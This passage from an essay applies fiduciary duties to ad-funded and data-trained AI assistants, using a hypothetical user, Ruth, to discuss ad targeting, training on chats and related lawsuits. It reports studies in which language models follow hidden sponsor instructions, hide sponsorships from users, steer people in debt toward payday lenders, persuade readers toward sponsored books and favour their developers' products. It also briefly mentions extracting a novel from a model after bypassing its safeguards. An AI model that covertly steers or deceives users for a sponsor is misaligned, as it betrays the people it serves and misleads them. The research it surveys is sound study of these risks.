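The no-conflict rule probably allows this targeting too, as long as the ad system really is separate from the assistant. OpenAI would like her to click, but that is unlikely to distort a recipe. This is close to what Lange calls neutralising a conflict. The argument is less convincing if she then asks whether meal kits are worth the price, because OpenAI now gains from one of the answers.

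The no-profit rule is stricter. OpenAI earned the $2.78 from something Ruth told it while it was serving her, so it needs her informed consent even though she lost nothing. For contextual ads, a short yes-or-no prompt should be enough, because she would see the ads next to the messages that led to them and could change her mind.

Suppose that in March Ruth says she owes $14,000 on her credit cards and asks for help with a budget. The assistant saves this in its memory. In June she asks which used van would suit her business, and under the answer she sees an ad for a loan for people with poor credit. The ad can appear there because the van conversation isn't sensitive. Ruth doesn't know whether her debt influenced which ad she saw. OpenAI says only that personalized ads may use "select signals" from her wider use of ChatGPT.

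A common worry is that ad-funded chatbots will exploit users' problems. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered an imaginary chatbot funded by personalized ads. They feared it would steer people who discussed debt towards predatory loans and show casino ads to people who had disclosed a gambling problem.

Under the harm standard, the result depends on whether Ruth could have found a better loan. If she borrows $10,000 at 24% when a credit union would have charged her 14%, she pays roughly $1,000 more in interest in the first year. To recover that money, she would have to prove that her remark in March led to the ad in June, and that she would otherwise have gone to the credit union. If the loan was as good as any she could have found, OpenAI keeps its fee.

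Under the no-conflict rule, there is a breach even if the loan is fair. Ruth is likely to ask the same assistant whether she can afford the repayments, and OpenAI earns more if people like her keep clicking on ads for loans. It also now has a reason, unrelated to her budget, to remember her debt. This seems to be a "real sensible possibility of conflict", in Lord Upjohn's words.

The no-profit rule lets Ruth recover the fee without having to argue about the loan, but the fee might be only $4. If she could prove that the loan cost her $1,000 in extra interest, she would do better to claim that loss. The rule matters more when many people are in her position, since a million such clicks would bring in $4 million. It would also apply to clicks that did no harm, so OpenAI couldn't keep the money by showing that most of the loans were reasonable.

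Consent is much harder to get for the loan ad than for the meal-kit ad. Ruth mentioned her debt to get help with a budget, three months before anyone used it to sell her something. Even a prompt about "past chats" might not remind her of the debt. A loyal developer would need to ask separately about using old conversations. It would do better to leave debts, illnesses and similar confidences out of ad targeting, because a person in trouble is badly placed to judge the offer.

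However, contextual targeting can also be intrusive. If Ruth kept everything about her finances in one long thread, an ad could target her debt without drawing on any memory. The distinction works best as a rule about purpose, under which an ad may be based on what she is shopping for now but not on a weakness she revealed while getting help with something else.

### What the ads pay for

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they fund access for people who can't afford a subscription. The model in *Monetizing Intelligence* supports part of this argument. A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to keep its cheapest plan poor, because a good one would tempt paying customers to downgrade. Ad revenue can make it worthwhile to offer a useful service to people who would otherwise get none.

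But other users pay for some of that gain. In the model, plans with some ads get worse, which leaves subscribers to the ad-free service with less attractive alternatives, so the company can charge them more. In some settings, consumers as a group do better under a limit on advertising than under a complete ban or no limit. Ji and colleagues assume the company has no competitors, but real subscribers could switch to another assistant, which would make it harder to raise their prices.

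The second argument is that a relevant ad is more useful than a random one. That is true of the meal kit, but an ad system usually measures relevance partly by whether people respond, and someone short of money may be very likely to respond to an expensive loan.

An audit published in August found that OpenAI's ads were more likely to appear on test accounts representing people from poorer neighbourhoods. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that four researchers set up 91 accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes, and collected 3,602 ads. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2%. If that held across the whole range, an account from a neighbourhood with a median income $50,000 higher would have little more than a third of the odds. The researchers couldn't tell whether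 the advertisers' choices, the auction or the conversations themselves caused this, and they didn't find that OpenAI was targeting poorer people deliberately.

The third argument, that OpenAI doesn't sell chats, answers a complaint about disclosure, not one about profit.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as the test began and explained why in the *New York Times*. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, she wrote, partly because they thought it had no hidden motive. She argued that advertising based on what they had shared could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to prevent. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because the company was creating a strong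 financial incentive to override those principles. She compared this with Facebook, whose early promises about privacy gave way as its advertising business grew.

Later events support her on the direction of targeting, but not yet on broken promises. The August audit found the ads clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had said they would be. But the targeting has become more elaborate. In February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant ad first. It now runs an auction that weighs bids as well as relevance. It also accepts customer lists from advertisers and lets them pay it to find likely buyers.

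The incentive to draw out more information is harder to observe. Marketing Dive quotes Dugan, an advertising executive who joined OpenAI from Meta, on someone who starts researching the best time for a family trip to the Swiss Alps. She isn't ready to buy anything, but he sees value in an advertiser introducing itself "at the right moment". The more an assistant learns about her budget, her children and her dates, the easier it is to find that moment. The assistant would also need to ask about those things to plan a good trip, so nobody could tell from the questions alone whether the developer had trained it to ask them for her benefit or the advertiser's.

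Advertising could also make people say less. In a survey of 1,000 American users cited by Ji and colleagues, 27% said they would be less willing to use personalization if their assistant had ads. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but anyone who did hold back would get worse advice, even if no advertiser ever used her information.

A developer could reduce both problems by targeting ads using only the current conversation and keeping ad revenue out of the measures it uses to train the assistant. It would probably earn less per ad. But OpenAI began showing ads in Europe without personalizing them, so it evidently doesn't need people's old conversations to start an advertising business.

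## Do commercial incentives change what assistants tell users?

OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Under the no-conflict rule, it matters whether money could sway those answers. Researchers have mostly tested this by telling a model that it works for a business with sponsors and then asking it for help.

### A cheap flight or a sponsored one

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models act as travel assistants on a flight booking website. They gave the models hidden instructions to favour three sponsoring airlines, picked at random. One version read, "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". In the main test, a user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one at about half the price.

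Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Their makers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

The requests hinted at the user's occupation and circumstances, and the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. One defence of this difference is that an extra $700 hurts a rich person less. But it also means that a remark about someone's job, made for some other reason, can determine how hard an assistant sells to her.

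In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the user had and what commission the website would earn. They then fitted a formula to the models' choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ user's wealth + γ × commission in dollars

Here α is the model's starting inclination towards the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to what the user loses, and γ is its sensitivity to what the company gains. If the sponsored flight costs $700 more, the fraction that β multiplies is −0.14 for someone with $5,000 and −0.0035 for someone with $200,000. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but much less consistently to the commission.

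A later study, *Just Ask for a Table*, found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. With a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users who had $500 and 93% of those who had $200,000. With a 20% commission, the figures were 10% and 90%. A human salesman would presumably push harder for the larger commission, but this model favoured sponsors because it was instructed to, and did so less often when the user was poor. So the temptation that worried Lord Herschell mainly affects the company that writes the instructions.

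Wu and colleagues describe seven conflicts. An assistant might recommend an overpriced product, interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsor's product, praise that product unfairly, hide the sponsorship, or hide a drawback such as the price. It might also send the user to a paid service for something it could do itself, or recommend something harmful.

When a user asked to book with a particular airline, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about the flights. But when models brought up the sponsored flight, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models most resistant to favoring sponsors in the main test, but it failed to disclose this conflict of interest 98% of the time.

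The most worrying test involved a user in serious financial trouble. The model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them in at most 1% of conversations. Every other model in this test recommended them in more than 60%.

### Asking for a table

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated these experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models that were not in the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average and the two OpenAI models 53%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to users who seemed better off. The OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000.

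The replication didn't overturn any of the original findings. The mistakes the replicators corrected were in their own first attempt. For example, they used another language model to judge whether each reply disclosed the sponsorship. At first the judge also saw the tested model's private reasoning, which users don't see, and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure. As a result, the models appeared to conceal the sponsorship only 3% of the time. The replicators had expected about 96%, based on the original results.

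Even with that fixed, three judges given the same replies from the main test put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. So the exact percentages in studies like these are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

The replicators also tested sentences that users could add to their requests to avoid sponsored recommendations. One asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. The table may explain only part of the drop, because the sentence also told the model to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table cut the open-weight models' rate to 2.4%, while asking the model to act as an independent adviser cut it only to 20%.

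So a user who knows exactly what she wants can usually get it. Ruth would find this harder if she were choosing a fridge, because she cares about reliability, running costs and delivery dates as well as price. She would also have to suspect that there was a sponsor.

Companies can't rely on simply telling an assistant to be loyal to the customer. When the replicators told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. In the original study, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time after a similar instruction, a higher rate than without the instruction. A developer that wanted to neutralise a conflict of interest would have to test whether its instructions worked.

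### Do people notice?

These experiments did not test how people respond to the models' recommendations. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a Kindle book to keep. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored".

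| How the site promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

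The score is the average share of the books people named as promoted that actually were promoted, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, compared with the search page. The warning and labels reduced that rate by less than six points, which could be due to chance. The five models did not differ significantly. One of them was Claude Opus 4.5, so a model that refuses to recommend payday loans may still be effective at persuading people to choose sponsored books.

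It is hard to show that anyone lost out. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were presumably no worse than the rest. When the researchers offered people $1 in place of their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

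A court applying the harm standard would probably find nothing to compensate. A developer that owed its users loyalty would still breach the no-conflict rule, because its chatbot was working for the seller while appearing to help the buyer choose. Only a book was at stake here, though, and people may check more carefully before they borrow $10,000.

*Ads that Talk Back* (Tang et al., 2024) studies a different method, in which the chatbot includes ads in the text of its answers. This lowered the model's scores on some standard tests by only about 2%. Qiu and Mei review this and similar work in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), and conclude that people often fail to notice such ads and can find answers with them at least as helpful as answers without.

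People care where an ad appears when they can compare versions. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared answers that differed only in the position of the ad, using 258 real or simulated requests. They tended to dislike the positions where the ad was easiest to see. When the ad was labelled, their preference shifted towards the end of the answer, where OpenAI puts its ads. An advertiser would usually want the ad to be more visible, so a developer that charges for attention has a reason to move it up.

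### Does obeying a sponsor show disloyalty?

The travel blog View from the Wing points out in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that researchers told the models in the flight experiments to favour sponsors. The results therefore show that models follow instructions, but they aren't evidence that ChatGPT or Grok steers its users. The blog also disputes treating the lowest price as the best choice, because a richer traveller might happily pay more to fly with Emirates.

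The second point is weaker than it looks because the researchers picked the sponsors at random, so differences in airline quality can't explain why models favoured sponsored airlines overall. However, if the models made reasonable guesses about richer users' tastes, that might explain part of the difference in how they treated richer and poorer users.

The first point is mostly right. Wu and colleagues reply that their instructions were suggestions, so each model could put the user first, and Claude Opus 4.5 often did. It is also hard to excuse promoting payday loans as obedience, because the instructions asked for a promotion only when the user needed it. But both replies concern the models' character, and neither shows that any company gives its assistant such instructions.

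*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that Wadi and Ma vary whom a shopping agent works for. If the same model favours a sponsor when it works for the shop but not when it works for the buyer, that bias depends on the role a company gives the model.

Showing that a company's interests changed its assistant's advice requires knowing what the assistant would have recommended without them. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability of recommending a product with the commercial intervention minus the probability without it. In the flight experiments, researchers could delete the line about sponsors and run the model again. Outsiders can't do that with ChatGPT, because OpenAI hasn't released a version built without regard to revenue.

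This gap in the evidence would matter a great deal in a lawsuit accusing a developer of biased advice, but less under the no-conflict rule, where a real possibility of bias is enough. The experiments show that a company could change its assistant's recommendations with one sentence, and that most users wouldn't notice. These results will be directly relevant to Grok if xAI lets advertisers pay to appear in its suggestions, as Musk told them it would.

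### Bias that nobody asked for

A model can also favour one side without instruction from a sponsor. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that it had affected the estimate.

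The same researchers took answers written by a single model, labelled them as the work of different models, and asked AI agents to grade them. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, while OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on one of two sets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

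Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank developers. They designed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first, which probably makes Claude look worse than other models. Many of the effects were also small. The results don't show that Anthropic wanted Claude to favor it, since a model could pick up a preference for its developer from training meant to teach it something else.

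Other studies disagree about how common such favouritism is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found a strong bias in models' answers about themselves, and traced it to the model knowing which model it was. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between human-written and machine-written texts. The models preferred machine-written text, but did not noticeably prefer their own to other models'. That paper's author has a stake in the question, as he or she runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. Both results could hold if a model favours itself mainly when it knows which option is its own.

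The evidence closest to a commercial product comes from *The Quiet Bundling*, which tested Claude Code and Codex on programming tasks that required calling an AI model. Each call earns money for the company that runs the model. When free to choose, Claude Code used Anthropic's tools more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. When told that the rival's tools were faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time.

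The researchers then gave the same Claude model the same tasks without the Claude Code software. It chose Anthropic's tools only 22% of the time, and 16% when told that OpenAI's were better. They traced the difference to text that Anthropic includes in Claude Code, particularly a description of when to use a guide to the company's programming tools. The text didn't tell the model to prefer Anthropic's tools, but the model treated it as a reason to.

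This isn't necessarily disloyal, since someone who buys Claude Code may expect it to use Anthropic's products, just as a customer expects a retailer's AI agent to recommend that retailer's fridges. But a programmer who lets an agent choose is trusting it with her money, and she may never read the line of code that commits her to paying the agent's developer. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, so the case also shows that a company can have this kind of conflict without selling them.

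### Ads written for AI agents

Other companies can try to influence an AI agent directly. *CAVEAT* (2026) had agents shop on a simulated website that put its preferred products in slots labelled as sponsored, near the top of the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running at low effort and with no instruction to favour sponsors, bought the best product every time when there were no sponsored slots, but only 63.3% of the time when there were. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its sales from none in 60 attempts to 48.

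Agents also get information from outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to call other software. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for ads in these tools in November 2026. Of 101,363 publicly accessible tool servers, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. Of 122,656 tool packages that people can install on their own computers, 52 served ads. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers couldn't inspect servers that require a login.

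The ads that did appear were poorly labelled. Only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and about 65% of the links had hidden destinations. Asking to buy something often produced different paid links from asking about it, but each tool's labelling stayed the same.

Suppose Ruth asks her AI agent to find a fridge, and the agent uses a comparison tool that earns a commission on one brand. The tool returns a list without mentioning the commission, and the agent recommends that brand. The tool's operator has made money from her request, but the agent's developer may have earned nothing and may not know about the commission. Even if the tool labels the ad, the agent might omit the label from its summary. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard label that the assistant's app could show the user regardless of what the model writes. A developer that owed Ruth loyalty would have good reason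 to adopt this label.

### What separating ads from answers leaves in place

A developer can remove the conflict that Wu and colleagues tested by keeping ads out of the answer and not giving sponsors' names to the model that writes it. The book experiment also gives some support to this design, since putting sponsored books first had little effect until the chatbot tried to persuade users to choose them. Google separates ads from answers less strictly than OpenAI does, because in some countries it also places ads inside its AI Overviews.

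A developer decides what kind of answers its assistant gives, and some kinds earn more than others. Suppose a developer tests two versions of its assistant, neither of which has any information about ads. When a user asks about a fridge that isn't cooling, the first version explains how to clean the condenser coils. The second mentions the coils, then asks whether the user has thought about replacing the fridge and what they could spend. People who use the second version click on more ads, so the developer releases that one. The developer has chosen the assistant's advice partly for the revenue, even though no advertiser influenced the answer and nobody told the model to sell anything.

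Qiu and Mei call this kind of influence behavioural redirection, meaning that the assistant steers someone towards an action, such as shopping, without promoting a product. They also describe framing, in which the assistant presents a whole type of product favourably, and the gradual shaping of what people want. Advertising labels don't help with any of these, because the answer contains no ad to label. *Selective Elicitation* examines whether an assistant could also influence a purchase through the questions it asks.

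A version of an assistant that earns its developer more can still be good for users. If Ruth's fridge is twenty years old, asking her about a replacement may serve her better, and an assistant that never mentioned buying anything would be less useful. The conflict arises when revenue influences which version the developer releases.

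## May conversations be used to train models?

Developers also use conversations to train the next version of an assistant. Even if Ruth never clicks on an ad, her corrections to a draft can help improve a product that businesses pay for. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company improves ChatGPT by further training it on people's conversations unless they opt out. Most users would not notice any loss from this, so it is a hard case for a rule that takes away profits whether or not anyone lost anything.

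### From a demand letter to a better model

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the main stages as preparing data, pre-training, post-training, and improvement after release. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Post-training teaches it to answer requests well. Conversations are probably most useful for post-training, because they record what people ask and how they react to the answers.

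Suppose Ruth asks an AI assistant for a letter demanding $20,000 from the refrigeration supplier, and mentions that she would settle for $9,000. The first draft threatens a lawsuit. She replies that this is too aggressive because she still needs the supplier, and the assistant writes a better second draft.

The developer first has to select the chat. It is eligible if Ruth has a consumer account with the training setting on and didn't use a temporary chat, which OpenAI excludes from training. A developer would probably favour chats like this one, where the user's reaction shows what was wrong with the answer.

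The developer then tries to remove identifying details. OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter for this. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. The filter might delete Ruth's name and phone number but leave the fact that she runs a catering firm in Ohio and wants to sell low-potassium meals to dialysis clinics. Someone in her trade could probably identify her from that.

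A person may then read the conversation. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users, sometimes reading whole conversations. Part of their job is to make ChatGPT less flattering and less inclined to present itself as human. They don't see usernames, but a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user can appear above the prompt, according to Constantin. So a contractor rating Ruth's letter might also learn about her numb hand.

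The developer can use the results in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it gives the model the request and a good reply, such as the second letter, and adjusts the model to make that reply more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers compare replies, and a separate "reward model" learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. A common formula turns the scores into a prediction:

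probability that a reviewer prefers reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the polite letter scores 2 and the threatening one scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a reviewer will prefer the polite one. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the reviewers' choices, then adjusts the assistant to write replies that score well. The developer can also use users' ratings to train the reward model.

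Most of the value to the developer comes from Ruth's reaction, which shows that people who depend on a supplier want a letter that is firm but friendly. The developer could remove the $9,000 figure, which is worth almost nothing for training. Her dialysis plan, by contrast, is valuable because of the facts in it.

### What a model can repeat

Whether a model learns a private fact from a chat depends partly on how the developer uses the chat. If the developer fine-tunes the model on a letter from the chat, the model learns to predict the letter's words, including any figures left in it. If the developer uses only a reviewer's preference between two drafts, the model should learn much less of the text.

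The assistant won't normally repeat Ruth's figures to the next person who logs in, because developers train models in periodic runs, but it could do so after a later run. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, cites research from Stanford and Yale in which models continued sentences from well-known novels. Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. The researchers also extracted nearly all of a novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Developers have since replaced these models, but the results show that a commercial product can store very long passages despite its protections.

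Ruth's letter would be much harder to extract than a bestseller. The researchers already had the books, so they could give the model a real passage and check what came next. Even then, they sometimes needed many attempts. Someone looking for the $9,000 figure wouldn't know what Ruth had typed before it. Models also memorise text more readily when it appears many times in the training data, so developers try to remove duplicates.

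Google tested its Gemini 2 models with an attack that disrupts a model's normal behaviour until it produces unrelated text. When the attack worked, about 0.2% of the output was memorised, and much of that was standard code or web content. Google found no personal information in the memorised text, though its methods could have missed some. Christakis found few public cases of a mainstream chatbot repeating identifiable private chats.

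The risk from an ordinary message therefore looks very small. It is higher for distinctive material that a user pastes in repeatedly, as Ruth might while revising her dialysis plan. A model can also repeat a user's idea in different words. If a rival caterer asks for an overlooked market and the assistant suggests dialysis clinics, neither a search for copied sentences nor a test that relies on planted text would find anything.

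### What the policies allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI described its practices across at least six documents. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, although the evidence for Amazon was a notice in its chatbot, because its privacy policy didn't mention AI training. The researchers found no clear way to opt out at Amazon or Meta. Only Microsoft listed the kinds of personal detail it tried to remove from chats before training.

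That study mostly covers policies from May 2025. Christakis compared five services in February 2026:

| Service | Does it train on consumer chats by default? | What does the user lose by opting out? | What can the company still use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | Nothing, and she keeps her chat history | Any conversation in which she rates a reply |
| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Her saved chats, and outside the UK and the European Economic Area some personal features | Chats on which she sends feedback |
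| Claude | Yes, on the Free, Pro and Max plans | No features, and Anthropic keeps her data for a shorter time | Chats that its safety systems flag, to train safety models |
| Grok | Yes | Nothing, and she can still use Grok | Any conversation in which she rates a reply |
| DeepSeek | Its policy allows training, but the default is unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's revised privacy policy of September 2026 still lets it train on chats unless the user opts out. The other companies may have changed their terms since February.

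The exception for ratings is easy to miss. Suppose Ruth has switched off training, but she likes the second letter and clicks the thumbs-up button. OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation, including the $9,000 figure, though she probably thought she was only rating the letter. A fiduciary couldn't treat that click as informed consent unless the button made clear what it allowed.

Deleting a chat doesn't always help either. If a human has reviewed a chat, Google can keep a copy for up to three years after the user deletes it, though it disconnects the copy from her account. Google tells users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". This warning is unusually direct, but it doesn't suit people who use a chatbot to discuss their symptoms.

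OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues argue that this wording makes people feel guilty about opting out. OpenAI also has a small conflict of interest, because it chooses the wording and benefits when users allow training.

The assistant could have a similar conflict when a user asks it for privacy advice. Christakis asked all five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would reach other users. Each called the risk very low or negligible, but then recommended precautions such as opting out of training or leaving out the most original parts. Chatbots are unreliable sources on their makers' practices, but none of them simply encouraged him to keep sharing, which would have suited a developer that wanted the data.

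### Anthropic's new default and the exemption for businesses

Until September 2025, Anthropic didn't train on consumers' chats unless they opted in or sent feedback. In August 2025, it announced that it would start training on them by default. Existing users had until September 28 to accept the new terms, on a screen that included a switch for training. Anyone who accepted without turning the switch off agreed to training. New users see the choice when they sign up.

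The decision also affects how long Anthropic keeps the data. With training on, Anthropic can store chats in its back-end systems for up to five years rather than 30 days, unless the user deletes them. The new terms also apply to old chats that the user reopens. If someone confided in Claude in early 2025 and reopened the conversation a year later, her current training setting would apply to it. A fiduciary would have to tell her this before she reopened it.

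Anthropic did at least ask every user, which is better than hiding a switch in a menu. But judging by the experiment on health surveys, many Claude users would probably have declined if the switch had been off by default.

Anthropic became one of the leading developers while training on very few of its users' chats, so they can't have been essential. But it gave up a selling point to get them, which suggests it expected them to be worth a lot.

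Business customers get different terms. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which lets other companies build on its models. Organisations can choose to share feedback, test data or API conversations with OpenAI and can change their minds later. So if Ruth's bank builds its assistant on OpenAI's API, OpenAI won't train on her questions to the bank unless the bank allows it.

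Businesses have trade secrets, duties to their own clients, and lawyers who read the terms, which is a likelier reason for their different default than payment. OpenAI also trains on the chats of Plus and Pro subscribers by default, even though they pay. Since the customers who do bargain get the opposite default, it is harder to argue that consumers would have agreed to training if they had bargained over it. A developer could answer, often correctly, that a company has more to hide than someone who wants a recipe, but Ruth has a free account and she has trade secrets too.

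### The contractors and the children's data

Law360 reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled people about their privacy. They say "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Cox's reporting supports the claim that outsiders read chats, but it remains unproven that OpenAI misled anyone.

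OpenAI has a partial answer to this. King and colleagues found that in 2025 the company already discussed human reviewers in its policies and told people not to enter information they wouldn't want others to see. But when 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users about human review, it didn't reply until after publication, and then pointed to a help page. One person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor was analysing their conversations. A help page might defeat a claim of deception, but it wouldn't show that Ruth knew a stranger might read her letter, which a fiduciary would have to prove.

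The other lawsuit comes closer to the no-profit rule. On October 13 a parent sued OpenAI on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the family's lawyers argue that California law makes ChatGPT's terms void for anyone under 18, so OpenAI never had valid permission to use children's data. They want to represent everyone in the United States who, since November 2022, accepted the terms as a minor and then used ChatGPT. These are allegations too, and no court had ruled on them when Bot Mutiny reported the filing.

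A day later, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, but also allege that it used children's data without proper consent. King and colleagues had inferred that OpenAI probably trained on teenagers' chats by default, because its policies made no exception for them. They found that Microsoft excluded users under 18 from training and Google asked teenagers to opt in, so a developer can treat teenagers differently from adults.

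The Hawaii family's lawyers want OpenAI to give up its gains through restitution or disgorgement. They also ask for a stake in the company, or its cash value, in proportion to the amount of text each child provided. They compare OpenAI to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and has to pay for the wine.

The comparison leaves out how much the winemaker added. As with the cell line in *Moore*, much of the value came from the company's later work, for which an English court might make an allowance. The amount of text is also a poor measure of what a child contributed, since a hundred pages of pasted homework might teach a model less than one sentence explaining why an answer was confusing.

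### Do users share in the benefit?

OpenAI tells users that training on their content makes ChatGPT "better for you and everyone who uses it". If thousands of people complain that demand letters are too aggressive, and the model is trained on those complaints, everyone gets better letters, including those who pay nothing. Training doesn't use up the information, so Ruth can still send her letter and sell her meals. Her own contribution is so small that nobody would notice if she opted out. But if everyone opted out for that reason, the assistant might improve more slowly, so a default that keeps most people in could leave users better off as a group.

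Fiduciary law partly supports this argument, because it lets company directors and lawyers keep using the general knowledge they gain from their work. A doctor who has examined a thousand numb hands is better at her job and may charge more for it, but few people would say she owes those patients a share of her income. Training a model on conversations so that it writes better letters seems similar.

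However, the doctor can't avoid learning from her patients, while a developer can run an assistant without training on its users' chats, as OpenAI does for businesses. The freedom to learn also covers general skill more clearly than a client's particular facts. It would allow a model to learn from Ruth when to be polite, but not what her prices are.

The small size of each user's contribution is a weaker argument than it seems. The Hawaii family's lawyers value OpenAI at over $1 trillion and say it has a billion users. If training on chats accounted for, to invent a figure, 1% of that value, the gain would be $10 billion, or $10 per user. Ruth wouldn't sue for $10. She would also struggle to show that OpenAI's profit existed "to a significant extent" because of her information, which is roughly the link that Lord Briggs required. All the users together might be able to show that link, but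 a court that considered them one at a time would find that no single user's information mattered, even though OpenAI would have no chats to train on without its users.

Under the harm standard, the developer would keep the $10 billion unless someone's secret had leaked. Under the no-profit rule, the developer couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody lost anything or that the information wasn't used up, just as the spare space on the ship was no defence in *Shallcross v Oldham*. It is less clear whether training would break the no-conflict rule. Training gives the developer a reason to encourage long and revealing conversations, but the questions that draw people out may also help them.

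Users share in the improvement to the model but not in OpenAI's revenue, and benefiting from the improvement isn't the same as agreeing to the profit. Ruth gets better letters, but so do people who opted out of training, and so does her supplier when he writes back. Consumer chats may also improve the models OpenAI sells to a large catering chain, whose own conversations it doesn't train on.

Users also can't take their contribution back, which is a strong reason to ask before training. At Anthropic, for example, switching training off stops the use of new chats but doesn't affect models the company has already trained. A developer can delete Ruth's letter from its files, but it can't easily remove the letter's effect on a finished model without retraining or deleting the model. American regulators have made a few other companies delete theirs.

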